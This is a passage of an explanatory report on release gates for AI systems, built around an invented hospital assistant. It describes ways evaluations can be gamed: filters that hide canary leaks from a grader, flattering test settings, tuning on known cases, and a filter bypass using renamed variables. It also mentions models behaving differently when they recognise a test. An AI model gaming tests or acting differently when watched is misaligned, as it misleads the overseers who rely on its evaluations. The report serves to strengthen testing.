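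A switch between two configurations or two ways of grading seems more likely than chance, because both models' rates fell in the same revision and later returned to exactly their old values. The change doesn't seem much like an attempt to make Astra look better, since OpenAI restored the worse figures within about a day and some of the other revisions favoured Anthropic's models. The episode is good evidence that settings can halve a hallucination rate, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

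A footnote on the same page may matter more for gates: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." OpenAI runs a model at several levels of reasoning effort and reports the best result. It discloses this openly, and the practice is reasonable for showing what a model can do, but a hospital that buys the model at a cheaper setting will get different results from those reported.

### Filters that stop only exact copies

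A privacy gate that counts exact matches can pass a product that still leaks text with small changes. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a filter that checked each token a model was about to write. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list taken from the training data, the model had to choose another. This blocked every exact copy of the listed sequences, but the models still produced near copies of memorised text with a misspelling, different spacing or "&" in place of "and".

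GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a filter to block exact copies. Ippolito and colleagues got round it by giving the variables in their prompt French names, and Copilot then completed a famous piece of code in the same style. In separate tests of unfiltered models, they measured up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near copies as well as exact ones, though they warn that their similarity threshold could count too many near copies or too few.

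Newer work finds the same gap in products that handle private documents. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, tested AI agents that pass summaries to one another, for instance saying that someone is busy without mentioning a therapy appointment. Deleting a list of forbidden phrases reduced exact leaks to 0 in 288 outputs for each of two models. A model judge still flagged 31 outputs from one model and 39 from the other for revealing the secret in other words. These counts are probably high, because the judge wrongly flagged some general language about sensitive subjects. But two outside annotators both found a leak in 10 of a sample of 130 outputs. In a similar check of 200 outputs, *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found that 100 disclosed sensitive content and that exact matching missed 12 of those.

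Deleting names doesn't help when the description itself identifies the person, as with the burned firefighter. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tried several kinds of redaction on 20 texts with details such as "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor". A small model judged that at least 95% of the texts still identified their subject.

The hospital's privacy test has this weakness because its grader is a program that searches the replies for canary codes. If an engineer adds a filter that deletes anything in the format of a canary, the build will pass with 0 leaks in 300, even if it still tells the billing clerk about diagnoses. The engineer may have meant well, since blocking codes that should never appear in a reply seems like a sensible precaution.

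A grader that judges meaning would catch more. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai et al., 2026) describes an email about a student's health that a small model rewrote to remove private details. A judge could still infer two of the three sensitive facts from the remaining hints, but it could infer none after the researchers added a final checker. This evidence comes from only one email. The hospital has a simpler remedy, since staff should already be reading all 300 replies for invented claims about patients and could check for private details at the same time.

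Wang and colleagues had more success controlling access than deleting words. When each fact came with a correct list of the people allowed to receive it, the two main models leaked nothing in 48 outputs each. With errors in 5% of the lists, they each leaked two or three times in 48 outputs. The hospital can build such lists from its existing access rules, and a product that follows them passes the privacy test by withholding facts from people who aren't allowed to receive them.

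### Using the defences together

Each defence leaves at least one easy route open, so a gate needs several.

| Defence | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or regenerated questions | Learning or fixing particular cases | Training on the same kind of question; lucky reruns |
| Omissions and refusals counted beside errors | Saying little or nothing | Pleasing the grader |
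| Settings and number of runs fixed in advance | Reporting the best of several attempts | Choosing among builds before the official test |
| Outside testers | Choices that favour the team that wants to launch | Faults in the test itself |

Scores can stay consistent even when the questions change. Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 new questions for every run, and a model's scores varied by only about one percentage point across three runs. This is feasible because a language model writes the questions from Wikipedia. The hospital's clinicians can't write 500 new patient records for every build, but they could replace 100 each time and compare the failure rates on old and new records. A build that fails on 1% of the old records and 5% of the new ones was probably trained or tuned on the old ones.

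The hospital's gate already freezes the build and names the grader. It also has to specify the reasoning effort, the number of runs and how to handle runs that break. *InclusionMed* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, allows retries but counts as failures any run that is still invalid afterwards and any task that times out. Without such a rule, a team could discard a bad result by calling it a technical fault.

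Outside testing removes some of the temptation to choose flattering settings, but it doesn't settle which settings are right. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, ran Astra independently and got 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Both scores are legitimate, but a buyer needs the one from the setup closer to the product it will use. Independent testers can also set unfair rules. An outside leaderboard, for example, let a few companies test privately and withdraw their scores.

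Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges in its own evaluations.

The hospital can put most of these defences in place. Somebody outside the development team, perhaps in the hospital's audit department, could keep the cases, run the gate once per build and log the result. It is harder to control how engineers choose among builds before the official test, because they have to test their work. They can use the practice cases as often as they like, provided nobody treats those scores as evidence for the release.

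## How a gate goes out of date

A test result is stale when it is no longer good evidence about the system people now use or how they use it. This can happen even if nobody games the test. The invented hospital's assistant might pass its gate in January with 6 bad summaries in 500 and no leaked canaries, but by December that pass could be very weak evidence. The assistant, its users, the attacks on it or the facts behind the answer key may have changed. The test may also have become too easy or too noisy to distinguish a good build from a worse one.

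### When the facts change

Suppose the hospital adds a test in which the assistant answers 500 questions about current drug guidance, with a limit of 5% wrong answers. If 1% of the remaining reference answers expire each month, the share that have expired after a year is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114

or about 57 of the 500. An assistant that gives the current answer to every question then loses 57 marks and fails without making a single error. It would already fail after six months, when the expired share reaches 5.9%. Meanwhile, a build that still gave all of last year's answers would get a perfect score with 57 outdated answers, so the gate would block the better build and pass the worse one.

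Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for expired answers in five popular sets of factual questions. They had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change, and searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. One set from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

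| Question set | Published | Questions | Time-sensitive | Expired | Expired as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 251 | 93 | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 450 | 287 | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 798 | 193 | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 160 | 59 | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 276 | 78 | 3.2% |

Between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers had expired, but these were only 710 of all 25,705 answers, or 2.8%. Errors on this scale probably don't matter when comparing models that differ by ten points, but they do matter for a gate with a 2% limit.

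The BoolQ figure looks too high. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. It also conflicts with another of the study's results. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. If 64% of the reference answers had expired, the model must have given a current answer that the key counted as wrong on at least 42% of those questions (78 + 64 − 100), but the reported figure is 17%. Without BoolQ, 28% of the time-sensitive answers had expired. Even that may be an overestimate, because the web search was only about 90% accurate in a check of 105 answers, and some of its mistakes would look like expired answers.

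Outdated answer keys tend to lower scores most for the models that know the most recent facts. Across the five sets, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for a current answer on 17% to 24% of time-sensitive questions, compared with 9% to 15% for the older Llama-2-7B. On TruthfulQA, these answers made up about 4.5% of GPT-4o-mini's total, which would use up nearly all of a 5% limit.

An outdated document can hide the fact that a test's answers are out of date. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B matched the current answers 2.7 percentage points more often than the reference answers, but with it, the model matched the reference answers 12.2 points more often. If the hospital's document library and answer key both still come from last year's dosing guideline after a new edition appears, the assistant will keep passing the test while giving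 the old doses.

The hospital's original test of summaries ages more slowly, because it compares each summary with an invented record that doesn't change.

Products in everyday use also have trouble with changing facts. For the October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The five criteria included timeliness (whether an answer is current) and consistency (whether it stays materially the same from day to day and under different wordings).

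Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims on the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but repeating them daily can help to distinguish random errors from real changes. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 20% of the time at random, about 14 of its 70 daily answers will be wrong, scattered over the ten weeks. If it is right for 56 days and then wrong for 14 in a row, either the product or the world has almost certainly changed.

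### When the system changes

A supplier can update a model without changing its name. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that the scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. If a hospital relies on a launch score, that score may therefore be for a version it doesn't use.

A pass can also go out of date when the instructions given to the model change. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked much less with the confirmation policy than without it, so if an engineer shortened such instructions to save money, a model that had passed could now fail, even though the model itself was the same. Hosting can have a similar effect, and Williams and colleagues suspected that it caused their largest forecasting errors.

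It can be hard to tell from outside which part has changed. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests ten leading chatbots every month on false claims in the news. In the September 2025 edition, the chatbots spread these claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Under a 20% limit, the average chatbot would have passed the first time and failed the second. Both the chatbots and the news had changed in between, so the averages can't be used to identify the cause, but the rise shows that relying on a year-old pass would be unwise.

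### When the users change

A change in the mix of requests can raise the failure rate of a system that hasn't changed. Suppose the invented hospital's assistant produces a bad summary for 1% of short records and 6% of long ones. If a tenth of the test records are long, the expected failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%, and the build will probably pass. Then the rehabilitation wards start using the assistant, and long records make up 40% of requests. The expected failure rate in use is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%.

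Old requests may also be less useful than new ones for forecasting. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were less accurate when they replayed the older public conversations, but that collection differs from ChatGPT's traffic in other ways too, so age may explain only part of the gap.

New users affect the privacy test even more directly. If the hospital later gives access to volunteers who help patients at mealtimes, the billing clerk's requests won't show whether the assistant tells a volunteer about a patient's HIV status when she only needs to know that he can't eat nuts.

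### When attacks improve

A model that resisted every known attack last year may fail against a new one this year. For instance, repeated sampling could extract far more Enron emails from Pythia 2.8B than the greedy test did. This is especially a problem for developers who publish a model's parameters, because they can't withdraw downloaded copies when someone finds a better attack.

OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) with a fixed set of attacks on subjects such as violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse them less often than Astra does. The comparison probably exaggerates Astra's advantage, because nobody had yet designed attacks for Astra. Its score on a fixed set may well be worse once attackers have had time to study the model.

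Even a new release may be tested with attacks that are already months old. The prompt injections that Gray Swan ran against Astra came from contests held no later than April 2026, and the model came out in September. OpenAI sensibly reruns jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, to check that old weaknesses have not returned, and also runs new rounds with its latest attacking models. The hospital could do the same on a smaller scale by keeping every request that has produced a leak and having someone outside the development team write new ones each year.

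### When the test gets too easy or too noisy

A test is saturated when nearly every system gets a nearly perfect score. OpenAI has dropped two of its prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for this reason. The automated tests that replaced them, introduced with GPT-5.6, may not last long either. Astra, from the next generation, resisted 99.99% of the attacks in one of them, and OpenAI now calls that test saturated too.

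A test can also stop being informative at a much lower score, when models reach its noise ceiling. Above that level, the remaining differences between models come mostly from faults in the test, such as disputed criteria or an inconsistent grader. OpenAI believes that its medical benchmark HealthBench, little more than a year old, is approaching its noise ceiling. The scores below are adjusted for length, on a scale of 0 to 100.

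| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change from GPT-5.5 to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 | +1.8 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 | +5.1 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 | −0.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 | +12.9 |

On the original HealthBench, a pass mark of 55 would let all three models through and one of 60 would block all three, so neither would help a hospital choose between them.

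Flat scores don't prove that a test has reached its noise ceiling, because the models might have stopped improving at what it measures. OpenAI's better argument is that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on OpenAI's other internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench did. Outsiders can't check this, and OpenAI's newest model gains most on the benchmark that OpenAI recommends. Still, a gain of 1.8 points over two generations is hard to reconcile with HealthBench being a sensitive test.

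A saturated test is a poor way to compare models but can still be useful in a gate. Maiorano keeps his context score, which stayed at 100%, as a sentinel because any fall would mean something had broken. But a check that always passes may itself be broken. The hospital can test for this by damaging a copy of the assistant, for instance by switching off its access rules, and checking that the gate fails it.

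### Keeping the question bank current

To protect against expired answers, the simplest step is to record the source of each answer in the drug-guidance test, the date someone last checked it and the date of the next check. Checking is less work than it sounds, because most answers don't change. In the five sets that Jiang and colleagues studied, only 1,935 questions, or 7.5%, were time-sensitive.

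Automatic updates from a search with 90% accuracy could make an answer key that is mostly current worse. If 5 of 100 time-sensitive answers have expired and a program replaces all 100, about 10 will be wrong afterwards. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe their search as a tool for analysing staleness, not a substitute for routine updating. The search would work better for flagging answers for a pharmacist to check.

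New questions should come from what goes wrong. Maiorano added cases from three sources: unusual requests during internal use, failures that the gate had caught, and attacks that the developers invented. He also balanced ordinary requests, complex requests, hallucination traps and safety tests so that easy everyday cases would not crowd out the rest. When a ward reports a bad summary, the hospital can write a similar case about an invented patient. It shouldn't copy the real record into the bank, because that would create another copy of the patient's data to protect.

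Adding questions makes scores harder to compare, as Maiorano's results show. His main question bank grew from 59 cases to 133 in four weeks. The table leaves out a few runs with smaller question sets.

| Questions in the bank | Runs | Task success, first run | Task success, last run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 86 | 9 | 94.2% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| 88 | 4 | 95.5% | 100% | 97.2% |
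| 106 | 8 | 93.4% | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 133 | 2 | 95.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% |

The score fell each time the bank grew and recovered before the next expansion. Maiorano attributes the overall decline to harder questions, which is plausible but can't fully explain it. When the bank grew from 86 questions to 88, failures rose from one to four. Unless he also replaced some old questions, the two new ones can account for at most two of the four failures.

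He also argues that the decline is evidence against overfitting, because a team that wrote questions to suit the assistant would see steady or rising scores. But scores did rise while the bank stayed the same size. That is consistent with engineers fixing the cases they had seen, and the new questions then exposing faults that the old ones had missed. Separate results for the original 59 questions would have helped show whether this happened.

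The hospital can avoid this confusion by keeping a stable core of cases and reporting its results separately. Suppose the current and next builds each produce 8 bad summaries on the 500 core cases, and the next build produces 7 more on 100 difficult new cases. The next build's combined rate is 15 in 600, or 2.5%, which is over the 2% limit even though it did no worse on the core. Running the current build on the new cases as well would show whether the next one is an improvement. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions. Engineers gradually learn what is in the core, so it can't stay the same forever. Replacing part of it at each release, as suggested earlier, is a reasonable compromise as long as the hospital runs both builds on the replacements.

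Results need expiry dates too. A pass could apply to one named build and expire after six months or when a listed change occurs, whichever comes first. The hospital should also record the scores used for each decision, because a score can turn out to have been wrong from the start, as Astra's first HealthBench scores did. The corrected card no longer shows those scores, so a buyer who had used them in a gate would have needed its own record of them to know whether the correction changed the decision.

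### Which changes should trigger a retest

Running the whole gate after every small change would use up the clinicians' time and the hidden cases. The invented hospital could decide in advance which changes require which tests.

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New model version, further training or a new hosting system | Full gate |
| Reworded instructions or new search settings | Full gate |
| New or changed filter | Privacy test and the count of usable summaries |
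| A new kind of document in the search system | New cases about those documents, and the privacy test |
| More documents of a kind already tested | None, apart from routine monitoring |
| A patient's data deleted from the records | Search for remaining copies |
| A patient's data removed from the model by retraining | Full gate |
| A new group of users or a new task | New cases for that group or task, and the privacy test under its access rules |
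| A newly published attack | That attack on the current build |
| A new or updated model grader | Fresh measurement of the grader's accuracy, then re-marking of the stored answers |
| No known change for six months | Check of dated answers, and a test on recent requests |

The rule for when new documents require a retest needs the most care, because a hospital adds thousands of notes every day. Another blood result wouldn't require one, but giving the assistant access to psychiatric letters for the first time would, because they contain secrets that the existing access rules may not cover. The letters can also change the answers to old questions, since the search step may now fetch a letter instead of the note it used to find.

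To carry out a deletion request, the hospital may have to remove the patient's data from the records, the search index, stored conversations and the assistant's memory. It can rehearse this by deleting an invented patient and checking that the patient's canary never appears again. If the hospital has fine-tuned a model on the notes, deleting the original note doesn't change the model's parameters. To remove the note's influence, the hospital has to retrain or otherwise alter the model, and the new build needs to go through the full gate.

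A partial retest can find obvious damage but can't show that a build still meets the original standard. By the rule of three, 100 new cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Frequent full tests, however, will sometimes fail a good build. A build with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 1.3% chance of failing the hospital's 500-case test, and if it is tested on fresh cases every month, it has about a 15% chance of failing at least one test in a year. The hospital should decide beforehand whether to withdraw a build as soon as it fails a routine test or to retest it while clinicians check every summary.

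### Legal duties after a change

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. These rules follow the delayed timetable described earlier.

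The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Under a law passed in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result would be acceptable, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. In effect, the FDA approves a release gate for future versions. It would be hard to cover unannounced updates by the supplier of the underlying model in such a plan, because the manufacturer can't describe them in advance.

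An assistant that only summarises notes may fall outside both sets of rules. Both also focus on changes to the product, but a new dosing guideline or a better attack can make a test result out of date even when the product stays the same. The AI Act partly covers this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to review their risks regularly throughout a system's life. The GDPR requires an organisation that has carried out a data protection impact assessment to review it, where necessary, when the risk changes. A new extraction attack could therefore be enough to require a review, even if the product has not changed.
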